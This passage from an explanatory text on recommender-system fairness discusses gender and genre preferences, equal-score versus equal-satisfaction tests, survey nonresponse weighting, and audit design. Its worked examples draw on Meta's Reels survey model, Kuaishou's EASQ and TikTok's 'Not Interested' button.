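The researchers then used the answers to predict each participant's gender. The table compares people who said they liked a genre "very" much or "extremely" with people who answered "not at all". An odds ratio above 1 means that those who liked the genre were more likely to be men, after adjusting for their answers about other genres.

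| Genre | Odds ratio for being a man | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 5.4 | 2.1 to 14.2 |
| War | 4.9 | 2.2 to 10.9 |
| Horror | 2.0 | 1.1 to 3.5 |
| Western | 1.7 | 0.8 to 3.9 |
| Romance | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.91 |
| Family | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.75 |

Action and romance fit the stereotypes. Westerns appealed more to men, but the difference could be due to chance. The interval is wide enough to include a strong male preference, so the survey does not show that westerns are gender-neutral. The survey recruited its 630 participants through social media and email, and only 14 were over 40.

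Roy and colleagues interpret the odds ratio for action to mean that men enjoy the genre 5.4 times as much as women. This overstates the result. The ratio shows that a person's answer on action is a strong clue to their gender, but it doesn't measure how much more men enjoy action films. For example, if someone's other answers, together with "not at all" for action, imply a 50% chance that the person is a man, changing the answer on action to "extremely" would raise the chance to 84%.

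The survey also asked people about their own tastes, not what they believe men and women like. Stereotypes are beliefs about groups, and they can exaggerate real differences. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work by Wühr and colleagues, which found that stereotypes about film preferences are accurate about the direction of the differences.

#### Guessing gender from ratings

Roy and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could use these tastes to work out the gender of people in MovieLens 1M and a similar dataset from Yahoo. For every film a user had rated, they counted how many of its genres were on a "male" list of six and how many on a "female" list of four. They gave both totals to a classifier along with the user's ratings. The classifier guessed gender better with the totals than with the ratings alone.

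They also propose measuring how stereotyped a dataset is by the share of users whose totals fit their gender. A man fits unless his "female" total is higher, and a woman fits unless her "male" total is higher. This measure needs a baseline because the male list is longer and includes action and comedy, so many women may also have higher "male" totals. If every user in MovieLens 1M had a higher "male" total, all of the men and none of the women would fit, and the measure would be 72% because 72% of the users are men.

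The study used ratings to infer gender and did not measure whether men or women were more satisfied with their recommendations. Its genre totals count a film the same whether the user gave it one star or five. It also did not look at who led the films. It matters to the MovieLens comparison mainly because the audiences for action and romance probably differ by gender, which makes average ratings in the two genres harder to compare.

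### Products with gendered images

Advertising can associate a product with one group, even if the product would suit anyone. Wan, Ni and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Addressing Marketing Bias in Product Recommendations*. They used data from ModCloth, a clothing shop, where the models in the product photos indicate a body type, and from Amazon's electronics section, where they indicate a gender. Their example is a woman who might like motorcycle products but passes over them because the pictures show only men.

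When few women appear in the sales data for motorcycle products, a recommender learns to recommend those products mainly to men. Wan and colleagues found that purchases were correlated with who appeared in the product images, and that standard recommenders were affected by these imbalances in their training data. Films could have the same problem if a poster discourages people who would have enjoyed the film, though the study did not test this.

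The study's data include customers' star ratings, so it did measure satisfaction. It compared the errors in predicted ratings across combinations of customer and product image. This comparison is fairer than the one on MovieLens because the score and the rating use the same scale and describe the same customer's opinion of the same product.

It still has two limits. Only people who bought a product rated it, so the ratings also leave out the woman who passed over the motorcycle gloves. In addition, a larger error does not mean the score is too low. If a system predicts 3 stars for one woman and 5 for another, and both would give 4, its errors are large but its predictions are right on average. To show that the system undervalues a product for women, researchers need to find that its predictions for them are too low on average.

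### Books and the gender of authors

In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2021) compared the balance of male and female authors among the books each user had rated with the balance in that user's recommendations. Common recommendation methods passed on at least part of each user's tendency towards male or female authors, but to different degrees.

The study did not measure satisfaction with the recommendations. Someone who reads mostly female authors and is recommended books mostly by women may be delighted or may have wanted help finding something different, and the balance of the list is the same in both cases. The study therefore measures how recommenders distribute attention between authors, but not whether female authors receive less attention than readers' opinions of their books would justify.

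Missing data on gender appears to be a bigger problem for books than for films. The project's data include 12.2 million books, and the author's gender is unknown for 59% of them. It seems plausible that gender is missing more often for little-known authors. If so, the results mainly describe established authors.

Researchers could repeat the MovieLens comparison for books and avoid some of its problems. The Book Genome Dataset from GroupLens contains tag relevance scores, authors, user ratings and people's judgements of how well tags fit books. A researcher could compare the relevance scores of romance novels that readers judged equally romantic, grouped by the author's gender. Any gap would be evidence of an error in measuring content. To find out whether readers are less satisfied than predicted, the researcher would need a different score that predicts how much each reader will like a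 book.

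## How to measure a gap between groups

A relevance score is meant to predict how much each user will like an item. If users have rated some of the items a platform ranked, researchers can look for a gap between groups in two ways. The equal-score test takes items with the same relevance score and compares how often they satisfy users in each group. The equal-satisfaction test takes items that users rated equally and compares their relevance scores between groups. Both are reasonable checks for equal treatment, but one can show a large gap in the same data where the other shows none.

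### Why the two tests can disagree

A hypothetical recommender scores 300 items from each of two groups of makers. In both groups, high-scored items satisfy users 80% of the time and low-scored items 20% of the time.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-scored items | 200 | 100 |
| High-scored items that satisfy | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Low-scored items | 100 | 200 |
| Low-scored items that satisfy | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
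| All items that satisfy | 180 | 120 |
| **Satisfying items with a high score** | **89%** | **67%** |

The equal-score test shows no gap, because high-scoring items are equally likely to satisfy users in both groups. The equal-satisfaction test shows a gap of 22 percentage points. Among makers whose items satisfy users, 33% in group B get a low score, compared with 11% in group A.

The tests disagree because 60% of A's items satisfy users, compared with 40% of B's, and the score is imperfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. They consider three conditions:

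- Among items with a score of, say, 0.8, 80% satisfy users in each group.
- Satisfying items have the same average score in both groups.
- Unsatisfying items have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the two groups have the same share of satisfying items. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can nearly hold only if one of those situations nearly holds.

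A platform that adjusts its scores to pass the equal-satisfaction test may therefore fail the equal-score test. For example, it could raise the scores of 133 randomly chosen low-scored items in group B. About 89% of B's satisfying items would then score high, as in group A, but only 46% of B's high-scored items would be satisfying.

### Which test to use

The equal-score test checks whether items with the same score satisfy users equally often in both groups. If B's items satisfied users 90% of the time at a score where A's satisfied them 80% of the time, the platform could satisfy users more often by ranking B's items higher. A gap on this test is therefore evidence that the scores are wrong for one group on average.

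LinkedIn uses the equal-score test by default for people and posts that compete for a place in a list, according to *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023). For the people who view the lists, it checks whether each group receives a minimum quality of service. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test can preserve existing inequality. If women are 20% of the qualified candidates for a job, accurate scores may produce a list that is 20% women. LinkedIn accepts this as "a *conscious choice*" and leaves unequal outcomes to be addressed by changes elsewhere in the product.

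An uninformative score can also pass the equal-score test. A model that gave all of B's items a score of 0.4 would pass, because 40% of them satisfy users. But it would rank B's 120 good items no higher than the 180 bad ones.

The equal-satisfaction test would reveal this problem because it shows what happens to makers whose items users like. It also applies to groups of users. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a woman interested in professional football, and ask whether an advertising system is as likely to show her a football advertisement as to show one to an equally interested man. A gap on this test matters to the people it affects, but it can arise because the groups differ in their share of satisfying items, even if every score is as accurate as the evidence allows. So researchers should report each group's share with the result.

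The tests can also give different results in real data. In the Facebook audit, own-group posts ranked 1.19 places higher than out-group posts at equal ratings. But the audit's published figures imply that the ratings of own-group and out-group posts at equal positions differed by only about 0.01 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. A post's position predicted the user's rating so weakly that a shift of one place could hardly affect the expected rating.

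### Testing a ranked list without its scores

Outsiders can usually see the order of a list but not the scores behind it. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) adapts the equal-score test to this situation. If a ranker sorts items by predicted performance, each item should on average do at least as well as the one just below it, whichever groups they belong to. If B's items repeatedly do better than the A items just above them, swapping them would improve the list.

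The researchers tried this method on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn system that chose which members to notify about a job. They ranked up to 11 of the top-scoring members for each of about 193,000 jobs. When a woman ranked just above a man, the man had the better outcome on average at all ten positions compared, and the difference was statistically significant at eight. Men also did better than women with the same LinkedIn score, which confirmed the result. The test shows that the scores underestimated men's outcomes, which combined applying for the job with getting a recruiter's attention. It did not measure anyone's satisfaction.

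The swap test can miss a small bias in a short list, because neighbouring items may differ so much in quality that a small penalty leaves the higher item better on average. The test is more sensitive when the list is long and neighbours are nearly equal. It also needs an adjustment if position affects the outcome. If an item gets 1.2 times as many clicks in first place as it would in second, multiplying the second item's clicks by 1.2 makes the two items comparable.

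In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019), Google's researchers avoided that adjustment by randomising positions. For a small share of requests, the system showed two randomly chosen candidates in second and third place, in random order. When a user clicked one of them, the researchers checked whether the ranker would have placed it above the other. They then compared how often the ranker would have done so for each group's clicked items, among items with equal engagement after the click. This is a form of the equal-satisfaction test that uses behavioural signals instead of ratings.

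Beutel and colleagues also separate pairs within a group from pairs across groups, because an overall figure can hide who loses. In their example, three items come from group A and three from group B:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the list | A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 | A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 |
| Item the user clicks | A1 | B1 |
| Correct pairs, overall | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Correct pairs within the group | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
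| Correct pairs across groups | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The overall accuracy is the same, but in the second case all of A's items rank above the B item the user wanted. An auditor could use the same design to study satisfaction by asking users to rate both items in the random pair.

### How noisy ratings create a false gap

In the equal-score test, ratings are the outcome, so random errors in them average out and only make the result less precise. But in the equal-satisfaction test, researchers use ratings to decide which items are equally good, so random errors can create a group gap where none exists.

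A researcher who compares posts with equal ratings can mistake fair ranking for favouritism. Suppose users truly like group A's posts more than group B's on average, and one post from each group gets a rating of 5. Some ratings of 5 are too generous, but A's post is more likely to deserve its 5 because more of A's posts are that good. A fair ranker that knew users' true preferences would therefore tend to put A's post higher.

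The size of the false gap follows from three assumptions. The score rises by b for each point of true preference and ignores the group. Each rating equals the true preference plus a random error. Within each group, the ratings have reliability r, the share of their variation that reflects true preferences. If the true preference for A's posts is d points higher on average, then:

1. Within a group, an extra rating point goes with only r extra points of true preference, so the score rises by br.
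2. The groups' average scores differ by bd, and their average ratings differ by d.
3. A regression that adjusts for ratings subtracts br for each point of the rating difference, or brd in total.

What remains is

false group gap = bd − brd = b(1 − r)d

If each point of true preference moves a post up 4 places in the ranking, the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, and users prefer A's posts to B's by half a point on average, then A's posts rank 2 places higher on average. The regression attributes 1.2 of those places to ratings and the other 0.8 to group, even though the ranker treated both groups alike. If users prefer B's posts instead, the false gap favours B and could hide a real bias against it.

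#### Three remedies

Researchers can reduce the false gap by asking people to rate each post more than once. If the errors are independent, the average of k ratings has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single rating. Two ratings per post would raise reliability from 0.6 to 0.75 and cut the false gap from 0.8 places to 0.5. The correlation between the two ratings within each group also gives an estimate of r, though it will be too high if people remember their first answer.

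With an estimate of r, researchers can use an error model to correct the regression. In the example, the regression coefficient is 2.4 places per rating point, and dividing by 0.6 gives the true value of 4. At 4 places per point, half a point accounts for the whole 2-place difference, so the group gap disappears. Ekstrand and colleagues note that recommender research rarely models this kind of uncertainty explicitly.

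The simplest remedy is to check d, since there is no false gap if average preferences are equal. Researchers can estimate the size of the problem from the group gap before and after adjusting for ratings:

false group gap = (gap before − gap after) × (1 − r)/r

In the American Facebook data, the gap was 1.22 places before the adjustment and 1.19 after. Random noise would create a false gap of 0.02 places if the reliability were 0.6 and 0.12 places if it were 0.2, so it can't explain the result. The formula does not account for politeness, which would push ratings of out-group posts in one direction.

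### When few people answer

*Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) gives an average response rate of 0.75% for online surveys, compared with 4.4% for surveys sent by post. Low response rates make estimates less precise, and they cause nonresponse bias if the people who answer differ from those who don't.

The usual correction gives each answer a weight of one divided by the chance that such a person would answer. Suppose a platform shows a survey to equal numbers of heavy and light users:

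| | Heavy users | Light users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers | 150 (3%) | 50 (1%) | 200 (2%) |
| Satisfied answers | 120 (80%) | 20 (40%) | 140 (70%) |
| Weight of each answer | 33.3 | 100 | |
| **Satisfied, after weighting** | **4,000** | **2,000** | **6,000 (60%)** |

Based on the raw answers, an estimated 70% of users are satisfied. Weighting counts each light user who answered as 100 people, which lowers the estimate to 60%. This lower estimate is correct if, among users of the same type, satisfaction doesn't affect who answers.

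*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to a large Google recommender where about 2% of users answered. Response rates were higher in parts of the data with higher satisfaction ratings, so the unweighted answers made users look more satisfied than they were. The researchers used facts about the user, the item and the situation to train one model to predict both how likely a user was to answer and what the answer would be. They then gave more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to respond.

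A few answers with very large weights can dominate the results and make them unstable, so the researchers capped the weights. Capping leaves some of the bias in place. In the table, a cap of 50 would give an estimate of 67%, closer to the raw 70% than to the true 60%.

In a live experiment, ranking with the weighted model reduced dissatisfying experiences overall. The reduction was largest among people who rarely answer surveys, while those who answer most often had slightly more dissatisfying experiences. TikTok uses similar weights. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) report in *USM* that the number of surveys a user has already submitted is among the most useful predictors of a new answer.

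#### When weighting fails

Weighting corrects only for differences in response rates that the platform can predict from its records. Suppose 10,000 users look identical in those records and 60% of them are satisfied. If 3% of satisfied users answer but only 1% of the others do, the platform gets 180 satisfied answers and 40 dissatisfied ones, and estimates satisfaction at 82%. Every user has the same predicted chance of answering, so every answer gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 82%.

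The usual checks would not reveal this error. In Meta's study of the intention to return, Bakhshi and colleagues confirmed that weighting had brought respondents and non-respondents within 0.1 standard deviations of each other on every recorded characteristic they used. That is good practice, but nobody can compare the two groups' satisfaction, because non-respondents' satisfaction is unknown. Christakopoulou and colleagues have the same difficulty. They tested their model's predictions offline against respondents' answers, so the test can't measure the model's error for everyone else.

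A survey can show a false gap between groups if satisfaction affects response more strongly in one group than in the other. Suppose 60% of users in each of two groups are satisfied, but only in the second are satisfied users three times as likely to respond as dissatisfied ones. The survey will show 60% satisfaction in the first group and 82% in the second.

If satisfaction affects response equally in both groups, researchers can compare the groups accurately using odds, the number of satisfied people for each dissatisfied one. Suppose the true satisfaction rates are 60% and 40%, or odds of 1.5 and 0.67. If satisfied people in both groups are three times as likely to respond as dissatisfied people, the survey will show 82% and 67%, or odds of 4.5 and 2. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 15, but the ratio of the odds remains 2.25. Equally satisfied groups would show that ratio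 only if the effect of satisfaction on response were 2.25 times as large in one group as in the other, so readers can judge how robust the finding is by how plausible that difference seems.

A better check is to change the response rate by experiment. Researchers could offer a random half of users payment for answering. If respondents in that half are much less satisfied than those in the other half, dissatisfied users who weren't offered payment were probably not answering. The POPROX team is considering incentives for its weekly surveys, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building a News Recommender*.

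*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that assigning users to rankers at random does not solve the problem either, because answering remains optional. If a new ranker annoys people, they may be less willing to answer, which would make the ranker appear better than it is.

### Different habits in using a scale

Even if everyone answers, two people with the same opinion may choose different numbers. Suppose one user rates three videos 5, 6 and 7, and another rates the same videos 2, 3 and 4. The difference may reflect response style, a habit of favouring certain parts of the scale.

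In the Facebook audit, Agan and colleagues normalised ratings by each person's own average and standard deviation. This removed differences in how people use the rating scale and turned both sets of ratings into −1, 0 and 1. The method suits an audit that compares posts within each user's own feed. The audit's results were similar with the original ratings, so its conclusion does not depend on normalising.

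Normalising removes real differences in satisfaction as well as differences in rating habits. The second user may have given lower ratings because the videos suited them less, but after normalising, every user has an average of zero. A researcher who then compared men's and women's average satisfaction would find no gap, however badly the platform served one group. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how strongly users prefer some videos to others. Ratings of 1, 4 and 7 and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 both become −1, 0 and 1.

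To compare satisfaction between groups of users, researchers need evidence that the survey question works the same way in each group. Statisticians call this measurement equivalence. A simple model is

rating = a + c × satisfaction + random error

where a is the general level of a group's ratings and c is how much they rise with satisfaction. If c is the same in both groups, researchers can compare how strongly each group prefers one item to another. To compare average satisfaction, they also need a to be the same. If a is half a point higher in one country, its users will look half a point more satisfied with everything.

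#### Testing whether a question works alike

One way to check whether groups use a rating scale differently is to have everyone rate the same fictional case, such as a viewer who waits ninety seconds to see inside a storage unit and finds old magazines. Suppose one group rates the video's worth to that viewer at 2.0 on average and another group rates it at 2.6. If their average ratings of videos they watched themselves are 3.4 and 4.0, the gap is 0.6 both times, which suggests that the groups differ in how they use the scale rather than in how satisfied they are. This inference assumes that both groups picture the same case and judge their own experience by the standard they apply to others.

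Another test uses several questions about the same experience. Researchers match people from the two groups who gave similar answers to all but one of the questions, then compare their answers to that one. If older people still give lower answers to "Was this video worth your time?", that question probably works differently for them. The test can't detect a habit that shifts the answers to every question equally.

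Translation is another risk. Meta's team had the questions for its 18-country study translated into local languages and then back again to check that the meaning had survived. This check detects a badly chosen word but not a national habit of choosing high numbers. The team's test interviews were all with people in the United States, so they provide no evidence about how people elsewhere understood the questions.

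### A protocol for an audit

#### Choose the estimand

The estimand is the exact quantity that a study aims to estimate. "Bias in the feed" is too vague. A usable version is "the difference in average position between own-group and out-group posts that a user rates equally, among all posts the feed could have shown that day". It specifies whose treatment is being studied, which score and rating to compare, which test to use and which items to include.

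Researchers should check the limits of a fairness measure before they choose it. Rampisela notes that many published measures came into use without any such analysis. For some of them, nobody has established which lists would get the best or worst score, or whether the measure can always be computed.

The definition of the estimand should also include what the comparison holds constant, such as topic or how much people use the service. Mehrotra and colleagues, who matched searches in their audit of Bing, point out that each added control reduces confounding but limits the situations the result applies to.

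#### Sample skipped items too

Surveys that ask only about finished items can miss a gap entirely. On the invented music service A, both age groups were satisfied with 80% of the songs they finished, so a survey about those songs would miss the 15-point gap in satisfaction across all songs. The Google surveys that Christakopoulou and colleagues used have this weakness, because they asked about items from each user's recent engagement history.

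The sample should also include some items that the ranker would have left out. A platform can do this by occasionally showing a random candidate, as Google did with its pairs. Outsiders usually can't, so their conclusions apply only to items that reached the list.

#### Blind the purpose and check the labels

People who know a study is about race or gender may change their ratings. Researchers should conceal the purpose until the end, then ask participants what they thought it was. Staff who record the data should not know the hypothesis either. In the Facebook audit, interviewers did not know the purpose, although they knew they were recording race.

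Recording people's groups incorrectly usually makes the gap between them look smaller. If two groups are equally common and 15% of labels in each are wrong at random, a true gap of ten percentage points will look like seven. In the Facebook audit, interviewers' impressions of participants' race exactly matched the participants' own descriptions 85% of the time. Where possible, researchers should ask people to describe themselves and use the answers to estimate the error rate.

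#### Set the sample size

The sample has to be large enough to detect the smallest gap that would matter. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total number of observations in both groups:

n = [ (z₁ + z₂)(σ₁ + σ₂) / (τ − t) ]²

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the outcome in the two groups, τ is the expected gap, and t is the largest gap the auditor would tolerate. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, z₁ + z₂ is 2.8.

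Suppose an auditor suspects that high-scored items satisfy one group 80% of the time and another 75%. The standard deviations are 0.40 and 0.43, so the equal-score test needs about 2,180 ratings of high-scored items to detect any gap at all. If the auditor would tolerate a gap of two percentage points, the number rises to about 6,050, because the auditor must then show that the gap is larger than two points, not just larger than zero. Singh and colleagues also show that the group with more variable outcomes should supply more of the sample.

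The equal-satisfaction test often needs more ratings. A platform knows the scores in advance and can survey only high-scored items, but it doesn't know which items satisfy users until they answer. If half of the items satisfy users, detecting the same gap of 80% versus 75% takes about 4,350 ratings, because the test uses only the ratings of satisfying items.

At a response rate of 2%, getting 2,180 answers means showing the survey about 109,000 times. The study also needs more ratings if each person rates many items, because ratings by the same person are not independent and each adds less information. With 20 ratings per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, it needs 2.9 times as many ratings, or about 6,300.

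Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If half of all users are dissatisfied, a group of three in which everyone is dissatisfied is inconclusive, since this would happen by chance one time in eight. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls this range of group sizes the "no-power" zone. It calculates that a group of ten needs at least six bad outcomes to show a significant disadvantage if the rate in the whole population is 30%, and at least nine if the rate is 50%.

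#### Report uncertainty

An audit should give a margin of error for every gap. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold produces false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. The margin has to allow for repeated ratings by the same people and for the uncertainty in any reliability or response model the analysis uses. Making more comparisons also raises the risk of false alarms. An audit that makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the groups don't differ.

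A gap that is not statistically significant may still be large. If the estimate is two percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 7, the data are compatible with no gap and with a serious one. The usual test starts by assuming that there is no gap. To claim that a system is fair, an auditor should instead assume that the gap is too large, and drop that assumption only if the data rule out every gap above the tolerated size. Singh and colleagues suggest this approach for audits that companies run on themselves.

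## Correcting scores with satisfaction data

An audit can show that relevance scores mispredict satisfaction, but correcting them requires a satisfaction rating, or a good estimate of one, for every item the platform ranks. Almost no items have ratings, so platforms look for patterns in the few ratings they have and apply those patterns to everything else. If the ratings show that people who like a video are usually satisfied with it, while people who finish it without liking it often aren't, the platform can lower the score of any video it expects people to finish but not like, even if nobody has rated it.

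Correcting scores with satisfaction surveys works only if the people who answer resemble those who don't, and if satisfying and unsatisfying videos differ in something the platform records.

### Meta's model for Facebook Reels

Meta trains such a model on its Facebook Reels survey about how well videos match users' interests. The company weights the answers to correct for nonresponse and converts each 1-to-5 rating to yes or no.

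The main ranking model for Reels is large and predicts many actions at once. A few thousand answers a day would have little effect on a model that also learns from an enormous number of views, so Meta trains a small extra layer on the answers alone. This layer takes the main model's predictions, along with information about the video and the user's behaviour and interests, and estimates the probability that the user would say the video matches.

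A very simple layer of this kind could use the formula

log-odds of a match = −1.5 + 0.5 × finish + 20 × like − 50 × "not interested"

where each word stands for the predicted chance of that action, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a match divided by the chance of no match. The weights are invented. For the storage-unit video, the main model predicted chances of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.01, which give log-odds of −0.6, or a 35% chance of a match. For the bicycle lesson, the predictions were 0.40, 0.12 and 0.005, which give 0.85, or 70%. The lesson now comes out ahead because the layer has learned that finishing a video means little and liking it means a lot.

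This layer has only four numbers to learn, so a few thousand answers are enough to train it. But two videos with the same inputs always get the same result. If one viewer finishes a video happy and another finishes it frustrated, the layer can distinguish the two cases only if some other input differs.

#### Accuracy on survey answers

Meta compared the model with the rule it had previously used to guess users' interests. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Precision, the share of predicted matches that users confirmed, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%.

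Together, these figures imply that users felt that about 39% of the videos matched their interests. The table converts the figures into approximate counts for 1,000 videos.

| | Old rule | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a match, and the user agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Predicted a match, but the user disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Missed a match | 215 | 133 |
| Correctly predicted no match | 416 | 456 |

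Beating the old rule shows little, because predicting "no match" for every video would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule was. The new model is clearly better than that, but more than a third of the matches it predicts are wrong.

#### Use in ranking and retrieval

In the last stage of ranking, the formula for the final score also includes the predicted chance of a match. Videos with a high chance of a match get a modest boost and those with a low chance move down, much as in the experiment by Bakhshi and colleagues on the intention to return.

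Changing the last stage doesn't affect videos that never reach it, so Meta also uses the survey model in retrieval. Meta reorders each user's list of inferred interests by predicted match and fetches more candidates for the interests at the top. It also trains some retrieval models to reproduce the survey model's predictions. This lets the survey influence videos that the main ranker would otherwise never score. It can also spread the survey model's mistakes, because these retrieval models learn from predicted answers instead of real ones.

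In live tests with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of content rules fell by 0.34%. If the 5.4% rise is relative and 39% of ratings were high before, the share of high ratings would have risen to about 41%.

Unlike most platform experiments, this one measured what users said about the videos as well as what they did. The improvement came without a loss of engagement. But the survey question was the same one the model had learned to predict, so the result does not show that users found the videos more worth their time. Meta's announcement also gives no margins of error.

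### Kuaishou's EASQ

Kuaishou gets even fewer answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes the company's system, EASQ, which learns from a single question below the video: "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and users answer it less than 2% of the time, so a million views produce fewer than 100 answers.

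The question appears only after the user has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that people have seen enough to judge. As a result, Kuaishou gets no answers about videos that users abandon immediately.

Kuaishou's engineers checked the answers against users' behaviour. People engaged less than usual with videos they called dissatisfying and more than usual with those they called satisfying. This suggests that people answer sensibly, but it can't show that their answers are more accurate than their behaviour when the two disagree.

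#### Separate parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. If one set of parameters learned from both views and answers, the views would determine almost all of them, because there are more than 10,000 views for every answer. EASQ therefore gives the answers parameters of their own, using a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In the lower part of the model, it computes

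output = W₀x + BAx

where x is the information about the user and the video, and W₀ is a large table of parameters that learns from behaviour. A and B are much smaller tables that learn from the answers. A compresses the input into a few numbers, and B expands them again. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million parameters. If A compresses the input into eight numbers, A and B together hold only 16,000.

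Higher up, the model splits into a behaviour branch and an answer branch. Both branches use the output of both sets of parameters, but training the behaviour branch on views does not update A and B, and training the answer branch on answers does not update W₀.

#### Learning from pairs

The answer branch learns from pairs of videos in which one got a better answer than the other. If it gives the better video a score of s₊ and the worse one a score of s₋, its error is

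−log σ(s₊ − s₋), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the scores are 1.0 for the better video and 0.2 for the worse one, the error is 0.37. If the scores are swapped, it is 1.17. Training reduces the average error, which moves the better videos up the ranking. Training on pairs suits a ranker because only the order of the scores matters.

Kuaishou ranks videos by the behaviour branch alone, so EASQ also has to teach that branch what the answers show. It does this with a second error, adapted from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on people's choices between two replies:

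−log σ( β [ log(m₊ / r₊) − log(m₋ / r₋) ] )

Here m₊ and m₋ are the behaviour branch's scores for the better and worse videos, r₊ and r₋ are the answer branch's scores, and β is 0.1. Training on this error changes only the behaviour branch, raising its score for the better video relative to the worse one. EASQ's answer branch keeps learning as new answers arrive, whereas in ordinary DPO r comes from a frozen copy of the model.

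The answer branch affects only how strong each correction is, and with β at 0.1 this effect is small. Suppose the answer branch scores the better video four times as high as the worse one, while the behaviour branch scores them equally. The correction is then about 15% stronger than if the two branches' scores were swapped. The behaviour branch therefore learns mostly from the pairs themselves in this step.

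#### Results

The offline tests used questionnaire answers from two parts of Kuaishou's service. The table shows how often a video the user had called satisfying ranked first.

| Method | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural ranker with answers added to its training | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Imputation Network, which predicts missing answers | 44.6% | 44.9% |
| SAQRec, which also fills in missing answers | 46.9% | 48.1% |
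| EASQ | 47.7% | 51.1% |

EASQ beat the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9% across all the ranking measures in the first scenario and 3.4% in the second. All four methods used the answers, so the comparison shows that EASQ uses them better, but it doesn't show how much a ranker gains from having them.

The live test addresses that more directly, because its control group used Kuaishou's existing ranker without EASQ. It ran for seven days on 5.1% of the main traffic.

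| Outcome | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Likes | +0.50% | +0.24% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.04% | +0.04% |

The improvements are consistent but small. If 60% of answers had been "satisfied" before and the changes are relative, the share would have risen to about 60.6% in the first scenario. EASQ also makes the ranker larger, which may account for some of the extra watch time. To separate the two effects, Kuaishou could have given another group of users a model of the same larger size that didn't use the answers.

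A later study, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), used EASQ as its control and reports further gains from correcting bias in the satisfaction labels. However, the "user satisfaction metrics" in its live test were retention, watch time, likes and other actions. Engagement rose in the test, which is weak evidence that users were more satisfied.

### User controls

Users can also volunteer a judgement, for example by tapping "not interested" or editing a list of their interests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) considers such controls the most accurate source of data on long-term value that many platforms have, but notes that only a fraction of users adopt them. A platform should therefore not treat the absence of a tap as approval, as the user may not know that the control exists.

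#### "Not Interested" on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used automated accounts on simulated Android phones to test how TikTok's feed responds to its "Not Interested" button. Each account searched for a topic and watched 25 videos about it, then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. For cooking, 44.5% of the feed videos were on the topic, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything.

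The researchers then copied a cooking account's viewing history to new accounts, which behaved differently over the next 200 videos.

| Behaviour towards cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then tapped "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Tapping the button reduced cooking videos to a level that did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no interest in cooking. The accounts had watched each video before tapping, so the tap affected recommendations more than the view did.

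The result was less consistent in 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, tapping the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did, while in the other five skipping worked about as well.

In the next stage, one account in each matched pair started watching the topic again while the other continued to reject it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if the first account then received significantly more videos on the topic than the second.

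| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the user, but the views look the same either way. A user who has taken up cooking again will be glad that the feed shows it again, while one who is trying to give up gambling may watch a betting video on impulse and still want the earlier request to stand.

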